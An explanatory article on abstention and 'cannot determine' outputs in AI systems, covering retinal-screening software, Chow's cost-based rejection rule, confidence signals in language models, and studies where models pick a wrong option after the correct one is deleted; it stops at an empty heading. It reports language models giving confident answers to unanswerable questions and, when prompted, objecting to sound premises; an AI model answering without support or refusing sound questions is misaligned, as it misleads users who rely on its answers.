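# Abstention and "cannot determine" options in certified and audited AI systems

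## What a "cannot determine" output is

Most AI systems that classify images or answer questions return an answer for every case they receive. Some can also return "cannot determine", "undecided", "inconclusive" or "insufficient quality", which means that the user will not get an answer. Medical image readers on the market have this kind of output, and the language models behind chatbots can produce it in ordinary words, such as "I don't know". Researchers call it the reject option or selective prediction, and Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, traces its theory to work that Chow published in 1957.

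Abstention means withholding a substantive answer and reporting that it has been withheld. The abstention option is the output a system uses to do this. A program that crashes does not abstain, and neither does a chatbot that quietly answers an easier question than the one the user asked, because neither reports that it has withheld an answer. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, starts from a question and its set of defined answers. "Is this tumour malignant or benign?" has two, and an ordinary classifier must pick one of them. An abstaining classifier has a third output, outside the set. In Rabanser's formal version, a predictor computes an answer and a selection function scores the case, for example by the system's estimated probability of being correct. The system releases the answer if the score passes a threshold and otherwise returns the symbol ⊥.

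It is easy to see whether a product abstained when it has a fixed list of outputs, but harder when it produces free text. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of test questions for language models, counts a reply as an abstention if it refrains from answering directly, including replies that express uncertainty or answer only part of the question. Another language model judged the replies, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled by hand.

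### Abstaining and refusing a harmful request

*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues of the research on language models, defines abstention more broadly, as any refusal to answer a query, whether because of the query itself, the limits of the model's knowledge, or human values. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, wrote matched questions for each ground. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous until someone adds the year of the version. "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" is about a book that does not exist. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock belongs to the third group, which is different because the answer exists and the model may well have it, but the developer has decided that the model should not give it.

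Only the first two grounds count as abstention in the narrower sense used from here on. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, make the same distinction between epistemic and normative grounds for refusal. One of their templates is a question about how to find a certain person's phone number. If the person is fictional, no number exists, but if the person is real and private, the model should withhold the number. Both requests can draw the reply "I can't help with that", but better information would turn only the first refusal into an answer.

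The two kinds of refusal are similar in the model's internal activity as well as in their wording. Son and colleagues compared the internal activity of six fairly small models (versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 with seven to nine billion parameters) on requests that the models refused and on near-identical ones that they answered. The shift from answering to refusing ran in a similar direction for both kinds of refusal, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means the same direction. A smaller part of the shift was specific to each kind. A count of refusals is therefore a poor measure of how well a model recognises questions it cannot answer, unless someone first sorts the refusals by reason.

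### Four reasons to abstain

**The input is unusable.** In July 2026 the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, cleared iPredict-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, the eye damage that diabetes causes (FDA, 2026). Its three outputs are "more than mild" disease detected, "more than mild" disease not detected, and insufficient quality. If a photograph is poor, the software first gives advice on taking a better one. If it still cannot evaluate the image, it recommends referral to an eye care professional. Images can also be missing. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, a study of retinal screening, missing images prevented RetCAD from analysing 5.7% of patients and IDx-DR from analysing 7.8%. IDx-DR needs two images of each eye, which is a problem for patients with only one eye.

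**The case lies outside the approved scope.** The FDA cleared iPredict-DR for use with one named camera, in adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The clearance does not cover patients already being treated for retinopathy or photographs from a different camera, even if the image is sharp and the software's answer is correct. To abstain in these cases, the software needs to know who the patient is and which camera took the picture, and the photograph may not contain that information.

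**The evidence does not settle the question.** In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog's owner writes that the vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The question is clear and the arithmetic is simple, but the owner has not mentioned the dog's weight. Schuster's example for classifiers is a tumour whose measurements fall where benign and malignant cases overlap. In both examples a true answer exists, but the available information does not determine it. Such questions lack answerability, which means having a correct answer that the available information supports. That information includes what a system learned in training, so a model asked about an event later than its training data also lacks the information it needs.

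**No listed answer is right.** In another of Schuster's examples, a classifier that can only output Husky, Labrador, Dachshund or Retriever is given a photograph of a cat, so every possible answer is wrong. The equivalent in written tests is the no-valid-option question, a multiple-choice question whose listed answers are all wrong. Better evidence does not help in such cases, since a sharper photograph of the cat would not make any of the four labels correct.

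The reasons can overlap. The cat, for example, is also outside the scope of a dog classifier. Other lists divide the reasons differently. Kirichenko and colleagues use six scenarios (unknown answers, false premises, stale information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent). Nearly all of these fall under the last two reasons here, because a benchmark of written questions has no blurred photographs and no approved patient group. The four-way division suits products in use because each reason calls for a different next step: retaking the photograph, sending the patient elsewhere, asking for the dog's weight, or correcting the question. With a bare "cannot determine", the user has to guess which step is needed.

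### What certification and audit add

Certification is a formal finding, before or during use, that a system meets stated requirements. It establishes what the system may do and on what evidence. An audit is an independent examination of records, outputs or controls against stated criteria, to check what a system or the organisation running it has done. FDA clearance functions as certification, although it does not go by that name. The agency found iPredict-DR "substantially equivalent", for its stated use, to IDx-DR, which was already on the market.

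A certificate covers a stated use and a stated level of error, and an abstention option affects both. When a case falls outside the stated use, abstaining stops the product from issuing an answer that appears certified but lacks the supporting evidence. An older clearance illustrates the effect on error. When the FDA (2024) cleared AEYE-DS, another retinal reader, it published results from two studies of 317 and 362 people. Measured against expert readings of retinal photographs, sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the software detects) was 92% in one study and 93% in the other. Specificity (the share of people without it whom the software correctly passes) was 94% and 89%. The FDA also reported imageability, the share of people who got a result at all, which was 99% in both studies. The operators were novices and had up to six attempts before the software returned "insufficient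 quality". Without the imageability figure, the others would be hard to interpret, because a product could reach the same sensitivity and specificity by answering only for the easy patients.

An audit needs a record of why the system gave no answer. The server behind iPredict-DR logs information about each transaction. If such a log records only "no result" for each abstention, an auditor cannot tell whether the lenses were dirty, the clinics were sending the wrong patients, or the threshold was too high.

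Operators could also misuse abstention deliberately. Rabanser showed that whoever runs a model can artificially lower its confidence for a chosen group of people while keeping its overall performance high. A lender could use this to turn away certain applicants by citing "uncertainty", and a certificate based on aggregate figures would not reveal it. An auditor who can check the reason for each abstention against the case itself might detect it.

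### A worked example: 1,000 cases

The remaining terms are easiest to define with an invented example. A screening system receives 1,000 cases and makes 80 errors if it must answer them all. If it can abstain, it answers 850 cases with 17 errors and abstains on the other 150. It would have got 63 of those 150 wrong and 87 right.

| | Forced to answer | Allowed to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Cases answered | 1,000 | 850 |
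| Right answers | 920 | 833 |
| Wrong answers | 80 | 17 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 150 (63 would have been wrong, 87 right) |
| Error rate among answered cases | 8% | 2% |

Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, here 850 out of 1,000, or 85%. Selective risk is the error rate among those answered cases, here 17 out of 850, or 2%. Dividing the same 17 errors by all 1,000 cases gives 1.7%, which understates the error rate among people who received an answer. Other ways of counting the 150 unanswered cases give different results.

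A false abstention is an abstention on a case the system could have answered correctly, and there are 87 here. A false answer is an answer given where the system should have abstained. The 17 errors are false answers because the system had no right answer to give on those cases. If a question has no supported answer, even a lucky guess is a false answer. These labels can only be assigned in hindsight. When the system abstains, it cannot tell the 87 false abstentions from the other 63, because otherwise it would have answered the 87.

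The error rate fell from 8% to 2% because the system abstained on cases where it was more likely to be wrong. Of the 150 cases it withheld, 42% would have been errors, against 8% of all cases. Had it withheld 150 cases at random, it would have avoided about 12 of the 80 errors, and the error rate among the remaining 850 would still have been about 8%. The system gave up 87 right answers to avoid 63 wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse an error is than an abstention.

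### Two opposite failures

A system with an abstention option can go wrong by answering when it should abstain, or by abstaining when it should answer. It can avoid the first error entirely by always abstaining, and the second by never abstaining, so Itai and colleagues report two rates: the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstains, and the share of answerable questions on which it abstains.

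*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 test of commercial software that reads retinal photographs, carried out at a community health centre in Punjab, India. Human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable because the photographs were too poor to read. The software flagged 4 of the 50 and read the other 46. Of the ungradable eyes, 21 had cataract, a clouding of the lens that obscures the camera's view, and the software flagged none of those. It also rejected none of the eyes that the graders could read.

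Language models have also tended to abstain too rarely. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 of them, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that the models were usually right to abstain when they did, but often answered when they should have abstained. Those models are now old. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) still describes models' abstention as poor, but it relies on earlier evaluations, so it adds no evidence about the newest systems.

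The opposite failure is to abstain needlessly. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of screening programmes, covers a study in which the software classed 36% of images as ungradable and an ophthalmologist classed only 16% that way. Each needless "ungradable" can mean another photograph or a specialist visit for someone whose eyes the software could have cleared. But the 20-point gap does not measure how many abstentions were needless, because the software might have misgraded some of the images that the ophthalmologist could read, and it was right to abstain on those.

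## When a system should withhold an answer

Assigning a loss to each outcome settles whether the abstentions in the worked example were worthwhile. Chow (1957), who was working on machines that read printed characters, gave a weight to each kind of error, to rejection and to correct recognition, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Highleyman (1962) set out the simplest version, which assigns no loss to a correct answer, some loss to an abstention and a larger loss to an error.

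### Chow's rule

Suppose that an error carries a loss of 20, an abstention a loss of 1, and a correct answer no loss. The unit could be money or the trouble of one extra appointment. If p is the probability that the system's best answer is correct, the expected loss from answering is 20(1 − p). Abstaining has the lower expected loss when 20(1 − p) > 1, so the system should answer only if p is above 0.95. For any error loss e and abstention loss a, the threshold is t = 1 − a/e, which is known as Chow's rule.

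In the example of 1,000 cases, each error carries a penalty of 20 and each abstention a penalty of 1. The system that must always answer makes 80 errors, for a total penalty of 80 × 20 = 1,600. The system that can abstain makes 17 errors and abstains 150 times, for a total of 17 × 20 + 150 = 490. Abstaining on all 1,000 cases would give a total of 1,000, so with these penalties a system that must always answer is worse than no system at all, even if it is right 92% of the time. The total also depends on which cases the system abstains on. If it chose 150 at random, the total would be about 1,510.

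If an error cost only 2, abstention would raise the total cost from 160 to 184. The break-even error cost is about 2.4, because withholding the 150 cases costs 150 and avoids 63 errors. Even at an error cost of 20, the total of 490 with abstention may not be the lowest possible. Chow's rule applies case by case, and some of the 150 withheld cases may have carried a risk of error below 5%, while some of the 850 answered cases may have carried a risk above it.

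Errors often differ in severity. Suppose that the loss is 20 for missing a disease, 5 for a false alarm and still 1 for an abstention. If q is the probability that the patient has the disease, reporting "no disease" has an expected loss of 20q, which is below 1 only when q is under 0.05. Reporting "disease" has an expected loss of 5(1 − q), which is below 1 only when q is over 0.8. The system should abstain when q is between 0.05 and 0.8, so it must be more than 95% sure to report "no disease" but only more than 80% sure to report "disease".

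### The threshold as a penalty

The same rule can take the form of exam marks. Count every outcome relative to abstaining, so that an abstention scores 0. A correct answer then gains 1, because it saves the cost of the abstention, and an error loses 19, because it costs 20 where abstaining would have cost 1. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose writing such a scheme into the instructions of tests for language models: answer only if you are more than t confident, since a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is above t. For t = 0.95 the penalty is 0.95/0.05 = 19, as before. For t = 0.9 it is 9, and for t = 0.5 it is 1. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

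Stating the threshold makes the test fairer, since abstaining often and abstaining rarely may both be reasonable under different assumptions about the penalty. Whether models adjust to a stated penalty is an empirical question.

### When nobody can price an abstention

A hospital may not know how bad an unread scan is compared with a misread one. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative that doesn't require this comparison, which is to set a limit on selective risk and answer as many cases as possible within it. A clinic that wants at most 2% errors among its answers would choose its threshold this way. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends capping the number of abstentions instead when the bottleneck is how fast someone can process the withheld cases, and credits Chow's 1957 paper with the best rule for that problem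 too. If two specialists can review 100 scans a day, the system should pass them the 100 it is most likely to misread.

These formulations still imply how much worse a wrong answer is than a withheld one, even if the clinic never states it. Once the clinic has fixed a risk target or a cap, someone could calculate that ratio from the resulting threshold and ask whether it is reasonable.

### Where the probability comes from

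Chow assumed that the designer knew the style of the characters and the statistics of the noise, and so could compute the probabilities exactly. In practice the system has to estimate them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that when these estimates contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that the probabilities cannot be known exactly in practice.

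*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a system needs to know only which side of the threshold a case falls on. If the threshold is 0.8, the system can answer whether the probability of being right is 0.88 or 0.96. Its confidence estimate should give riskier cases lower scores. Good ranking doesn't guarantee calibration, which is also needed if the threshold is to reflect the actual chance of being right. When the estimate is calibrated, about 95% of the answers given with 95% confidence are right.

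Of the several ways to get this estimate from a language model, the most direct is to use the probability that the model assigns to its own words. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for every possible next token. In a multiple-choice test, a researcher can read off the probability of the chosen option's number. For a free-text answer, the usual measure is the average log-probability of its tokens. The raw figures are often too high. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, corrected those of GPT-4o by dividing the model's internal scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The best constant, fitted on 1,000 separate questions, was 4.1 (a constant of 1 would have changed nothing). After this correction, confidence and accuracy differed by under five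 percentage points on average. Free-text answers are also harder to measure because a model may be certain of a fact but divide its probability among many ways of phrasing it.

A model can also state its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model the question, the options and the answer it had given, and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This method works even when the developer does not publish token probabilities. But in all four models they analysed, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the corrected token probabilities did, and the correlation between the two measures was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

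In a related method, researchers ask the model to judge its answer and read the probability it assigns to a token such as "true", instead of having it state a confidence level. This probability is called P(True). They can also ask the model, before it answers, whether it can answer correctly. This gives P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". Both measures depend on the model's ability to recognise a mistake it has made or is about to make, which varies greatly between models.

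In repeated sampling, the system answers the same question several times, with some randomness, and measures how well the answers agree, so it doesn't need to ask the model about itself. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. For longer answers, a measure called semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning, so that two phrasings of the same fact count as agreement. Sampling takes extra computation, and it cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time. In ten trials, the same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always replied 2 or 3, although the correct answer is 1. A similar check for image classification compares the outputs of several separately trained models.

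Anyone with access to a model's internals can train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's hidden states as input. Hidden states are the long lists of numbers that represent a question as the model processes it. Researchers collect them for questions with known labels, such as "answerable" and "unanswerable", and train the probe to predict the label. The probe can then score new questions before the model writes anything. However, it may learn incidental features of its training questions and be less accurate on other kinds of questions.

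Other checks use only the input. A retinal reader can measure whether a photograph is sharp, and a hospital system can compare the patient's age and the camera model with the approved scope. In *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to predict, from the recent shape of a series of measurements, how large a forecasting error would be compared with others in the same series, so that a system can decide to abstain before it makes a forecast. The second model ranked the errors well on new forecasts for series like those in its training data (rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.90), but less well on other collections of series until the researchers retrained it on some of the new data. They also warn against using the width of a forecast's uncertainty range as a substitute, because a forecaster can give narrow ranges in conditions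 where its forecasts are systematically wrong. Input checks can also miss difficult cases, since a sharp photograph of an eligible patient may still be borderline.

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, gives a test for whether any of these signals is good enough to use. Raising the threshold never lowers accuracy among the answered cases if, and only if, no band of confidence scores is more accurate than the cases above it. An operator can check this on past cases. Doku found that whether a signal works depends on why the system is uncertain. When a film recommender had little data on a new user, the number of past ratings was a good signal. It failed when tastes had changed over time, because a long history can reflect preferences that the user no longer has. Raising the threshold then lowered accuracy at three points, as many as with random abstention. Disagreement between models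 and measures of how recent the data were did better, but accuracy still fell at one or two points.

### Answer confidence and answerability

A model may answer a question wrongly, or the question may have no supported answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tests whether the same signal detects both cases, using five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. These are small models from 2024, so the results may not carry over to the largest current ones.

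The first set of questions came from SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes ordinary factual questions with ones that have no determinate answer. Wagner gave most models 150 of each kind and sorted the questions into three groups: those answered correctly, answerable ones answered wrongly, and unanswerable ones. For every question, Wagner recorded the model's hidden states and two measures of answer confidence based on token probabilities. Wagner then trained simple classifiers on each source to separate right answers from wrong ones, and answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

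The results are in AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates two groups. For right and wrong answers, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The lower half of the table covers CREPE, a second benchmark, where the task was to distinguish questions with sound premises from questions with false ones.

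| Signal and task | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfAware: answer confidence, right or wrong | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| SelfAware: answer confidence, answerable or not | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| SelfAware: hidden states, right or wrong | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| SelfAware: hidden states, answerable or not | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
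| CREPE: answer confidence | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| CREPE: P(IK) | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| CREPE: asking whether the premise is sound | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| CREPE: hidden states | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

On SelfAware, answer confidence predicted fairly well whether an attempted answer was right, at least in the four smaller models, but it predicted poorly whether the question had an answer. In Gemma 2 2B, average confidence on unanswerable questions was about the same as on questions the model got wrong, and if anything slightly higher. The figures for right and wrong answers are rough because the models answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly, which left few right answers to test on.

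Much of what the probe detected in hidden states could be vocabulary, despite its near-perfect figures. SelfAware took its two kinds of question from different sources, which use different words, and a classifier given only the words of each question reached 0.87. Asking the model also worked in some cases. P(IK) reached 0.88 on Gemma and 0.81 on Llama, but only 0.61 to 0.66 on the Qwen models.

CREPE is a harder and fairer test. Its questions are real ones from a Reddit forum, and those that rest on a false premise come from the same people, writing in the same way, as those that don't. The word-only classifier scored 0.59. Answer confidence was at or near chance, so the models answered questions with false premises as fluently as sound ones. Hidden states reached 0.69 to 0.73. A simpler kind of probe reached 0.74 to 0.78, the best of the signals that Wagner tested but still far from reliable.

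Answer confidence does work on one kind of unanswerable question. When Wagner asked Gemma about countries that do not exist, answer confidence scored 0.90 at detecting these questions, because the model was less confident when it encountered unfamiliar names. It works less well on unanswerable questions that look ordinary.

Telling a model to watch for false premises is not enough, because it can make the model more willing to object without making it much better at recognizing when it should. Under a standard prompt, Llama 3.1 8B challenged none of the false premises in a set of CREPE questions. When Wagner told it to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones, objecting in one case that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Giving the instruction only for questions that the probe scored as doubtful lowered these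 rates to 42% and 14%.

These results are consistent with Chow's rule. The probability of a correct answer is the probability that the question is answerable, multiplied by the probability of getting it right if it is. If a model would be right 96% of the time when the premise is sound, but the premise has only a 60% chance of being sound, the probability of a correct answer is about 58%, far below a threshold of 95%. A system that uses only answer confidence would still answer, because that confidence would be around 96%. A system therefore needs to estimate both factors. Wagner sets a threshold for each and certifies a separate limit on each kind of error.

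### Whether confidence drives abstention

Researchers can extract a confidence signal from a model even if the model doesn't use that signal to decide when to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether it is used, with 1,000 factual questions that each had four options. They first measured confidence without an abstention option, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to decline. They warned in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, and its first-round confidence predicted which ones far better than the questions' difficulty or wording did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its corrected confidence was about 77%. Under Chow's rule, that threshold would suit someone for whom an error is about 4.3 times as bad as an abstention.

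Even so, GPT-4o was poor at choosing which questions to decline. Its accuracy rose only from 64% on all questions to 69% on those it answered. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right, only slightly below its overall rate.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose internals are open. They averaged its internal activity separately over 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence answers and took the difference. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference did not simply reflect correctness. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on new questions, a technique called activation steering. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence, compared with 28.2% without steering.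 Accuracy on the answered questions also fell, from 59.2% to 53.7%. The researchers estimated that about 67% of the effect came through changes in confidence and 26% through a change in how the model used confidence to decide whether to answer.

The steering experiment has a weakness because the researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstention option. The pattern they added may therefore carry the choice to abstain as well as confidence, and their estimate of how the effect arose uses a similar measure. The first experiment avoids this problem because they measured confidence before an abstention option existed, but it shows only a correlation. Together the two experiments make a good case that confidence influences abstention, but they do not show that a model's confidence is accurate enough to rely on. Stated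 confidence helped to predict abstention in all four models (the others were versions of DeepSeek and Qwen), even though it was the poorer guide to whether an answer was right.

### A tunable threshold or a mandatory "Undetermined"

Under Chow's rule, an operator can raise or lower the threshold as the penalties for errors and abstentions change. Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, rejects this for high-stakes uses such as elections, credit and medical triage. In these uses, Jülich argues, a system may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a warrant that outsiders can inspect and challenge. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined", with a reason. Jülich calls the warrant a certificate, but it applies to a single answer, unlike the certification of a product. The requirement for a warrant comes from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that nobody may assert a mathematical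 statement without a construction that proves it.

In Jülich's example, users ask a chatbot whether a minister is corrupt. The chatbot scores the evidence from 0 to 1, and a public authority has set 0.7 as the threshold for asserting the accusation. An ordinary system might compute a score of 0.73 and reply that corruption is likely. Jülich's system computes a range of defensible scores. When the only evidence is press reports and anonymous allegations, the range is 0.42 to 0.81, which includes 0.7, so the output is "Undetermined". After an official inquiry publishes documents and sworn testimony, the range becomes 0.76 to 0.84 and the system may assert the accusation. If the inquiry had cleared the minister, the range might have been 0.12 to 0.29, and the system could have denied the accusation.

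A short proof supports calling the "Undetermined" option mandatory. If a system always answers yes or no, and every answer has a valid warrant, then running the system settles every case within its scope. So if no available warrant settles certain cases, a system limited to yes and no must answer some of them without one. Jülich correctly describes the proof as elementary. It shows that "Undetermined" is unavoidable if an answer needs a warrant, but it doesn't establish that an answer needs one.

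The reason to withhold an answer has to come from the position of the person the answer affects. Someone accused of corruption or refused a loan can dispute a document or a stated assumption, but not a confidence of 96%. A system's good average record is also no evidence about that particular person. The operator who sets the threshold may gain from answering more cases while other people bear the errors. In Wagner's results, answer confidence was least informative on ordinary-looking questions with false premises, where users are also unlikely to notice a problem.

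The first argument for a tunable threshold is that abstaining can do harm. A patient whose scan goes unread may lose their sight. Suppose that in the worked example a warrant rule eliminated all errors but left 600 of the 1,000 cases undetermined. The total weighted harm would be 600, compared with 490 for the system that made 17 errors. A rule that ignores these weights cannot show that the second system did less harm. Stating the weights also lets a regulator challenge them, for example by asking why a missed disease counts as 20 and not 50. Finally, much useful medical evidence is statistical and offers no proof about the individual patient.

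The two views are closer than the word "mandatory" suggests. Jülich accepts statistical guarantees as warrants if their assumptions are explicit, and lets institutions set the required level of evidence. Jülich also concedes that strict mathematical bounds on large models are often too wide to be useful, and that a system under this rule would abstain often. It concedes too that the rule does not suit decisions such as emergency braking. For a retinal reader with a tested error rate and a published threshold, both views could recommend the same output for nearly every patient.

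Chow's rule and Jülich's position differ when the estimated probability is high but the system has no warrant that anyone can check. If the chatbot's estimate that the minister is corrupt is 0.97 and the threshold is 0.95, Chow's rule favours answering, however the system arrived at its figure. Jülich would withhold the answer until the system could show grounds for it. A defender of Chow's rule could reply that a false accusation should carry a penalty far higher than 20, but raising the penalty doesn't let anyone challenge an unexplained estimate. Jülich's position is therefore stronger for public accusations and for decisions that people have a right to contest. The case for Chow's rule is stronger in screening, where a doctor can re-examine the patient and delay does harm of its own.

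Jülich notes that even under a mandatory rule, a vendor could adjust how often its system abstains by narrowing the declared scope, reducing the computing time allowed for finding a warrant, or changing what counts as one. Jülich proposes fixing these settings in advance, under outside audit, and tracking abstentions by group, since people poorly represented in the data may receive "Undetermined" more often than others.

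## Do models treat the option as a wrong answer to eliminate?

To test whether a model uses an abstention option, researchers take a multiple-choice question with a known answer, delete that answer from the list, and check whether the model abstains or picks a wrong option. Most models tested this way have often picked a wrong option. They may be eliminating "none of these" as an unlikely answer, the way a person taking an exam would.

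Elimination is a standard exam technique. A candidate who can rule out two of a question's four options can guess between the other two and be right half the time instead of a quarter. This only works if the right answer is listed. Nearly all the multiple-choice questions that researchers use on language models do list it, so a model trained on many of them could learn to answer as if the right answer is always there, and to treat an occasional "none of these" or "cannot be determined" as likely filler.

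### One question, intact and altered

In an invented exam question, a wasp stings a man, and within minutes his throat swells, he wheezes and his blood pressure falls. Which drug should he get first?

- A. Adrenaline, injected into the thigh
- B. An antihistamine
- C. A corticosteroid
- D. Inhaled salbutamol

The correct answer is A, adrenaline. One candidate may know this. Another may rule out corticosteroids because they take hours to work, and inhaled salbutamol because it does little for blood pressure, then guess between A and B. A third may compare all four options and judge that A fits best. All three can choose A, so a right answer is weak evidence of how a candidate reached it.

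If option A is removed, the candidate who knows the treatment won't find adrenaline and should abstain. The candidate who eliminates crosses off C and D as before and is left with the antihistamine, which may also look like the best fit to the candidate who compares. All three remaining drugs look plausible because they have some place in treating allergic reactions, but starting with any of them would delay the drug that could save the man's life.

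Results depend heavily on how test designers handle abstention. Some list "None of these" among the answers, where a model can select or eliminate it like any other option. Others leave it off the list and say in the instructions that the model may abstain. A few require the model to choose an answer.

### How often models answer anyway

The first large comparisons found that models do worse when "None of the above" is the right answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and found that performance fell by 30% to 50% in such cases. The fall was much smaller in mathematics (14.6%) than in business ethics (48.1%). *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the right answer in 100 medical exam questions with "None of the other answers", and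 a clinician checked the altered questions. On the 68 that passed, six models, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-4o, scored between 9 and 38 percentage points lower than on the originals.

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, used newer models and a larger test. They took 500 questions from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams, deleted the correct option from half of them, and shuffled the two halves together. The prompt asked for the best answer, or for an abstention if no option was appropriate. The list of options did not include abstention, so the model had to return "null" instead of a letter to abstain. A second "safety" prompt added that the model must abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct.

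The table gives the share of altered MedQA questions on which each model gave a false answer.

| Model | Baseline prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |

The average was about 70% with the first prompt and 48% with the second. A parallel test on 490 questions from African medical schools gave almost the same averages. With the safety prompt, accuracy on the intact questions fell by an average of only one percentage point in the four models other than Grok 3. Grok 3 improved most on the altered questions but lost more accuracy on the intact ones.

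These rates are probably somewhat too high. Medical exams often ask for the "most appropriate" next step, and once the right step is removed, the best remaining option arguably qualifies. The clinician in the 2025 study kept only 68 of 100 altered questions. Handler and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that study, describe no such check. If 32% of their altered questions also still had a defensible answer, and the models answered all of those, the average false-answer rate on the remaining questions would be about 56% instead of 70%. Flawed questions are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the high rates.

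### Ignorance of the answer

A model that can't identify the treatment for a severe allergic reaction can't detect that the treatment is missing from the options. To separate missing knowledge from a failure to abstain, Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, looked at questions that a model could already solve. They used ten-option mathematics questions, where it is easier to be sure that no remaining option is right. Filtering out doubtful cases left 1,118 questions. Each model first answered the original questions several times. It then got the same questions with the correct option removed and an instruction to abstain if no listed option was valid. A right answer scored 4 points, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1.

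All nine models gave some false answers on questions they had solved in every run. The rate was 8.6% for Qwen3-8B, 9.1% for Gemini 3.0 Flash, 10.2% for GPT-5, 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 45.5% for GPT-4.1 nano. Qwen3-8B's figure is less certain because only about 77% of its responses were usable. Lack of knowledge explains only a small part of the false answers. GPT-5 mini got 97.5% of the original questions right, which implies that more than four-fifths of its false answers were on questions it had solved every time.

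The same pattern appears outside mathematics. On 340 questions from various subjects, GPT-5 mini gave false answers to 42% of those it had solved consistently, and Qwen3-8B to 33%. In an earlier study, *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) checked knowledge differently, keeping only questions that a model answered correctly whatever the order of the options. When they replaced the right answer with "None of the above", GPT-4o selected that option on 60% of the MMLU questions and Llama 3 70B on 23%.

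This argument has a gap, because a model that reliably eliminates the same nine options will be right in every run and every order, even if it can't work out the answer without seeing the options. Solving a question consistently therefore doesn't prove that the model would detect a missing answer. Tests with simple arithmetic avoid this problem. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) asked models for sums as easy as 0 + 0 and offered only wrong answers, such as 1 and 4. GPT-4o got every sum right when the correct answer was one of two options. When both were wrong, it almost always picked one anyway, although it could almost certainly work out the sum.

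### Obedience to the instruction to choose

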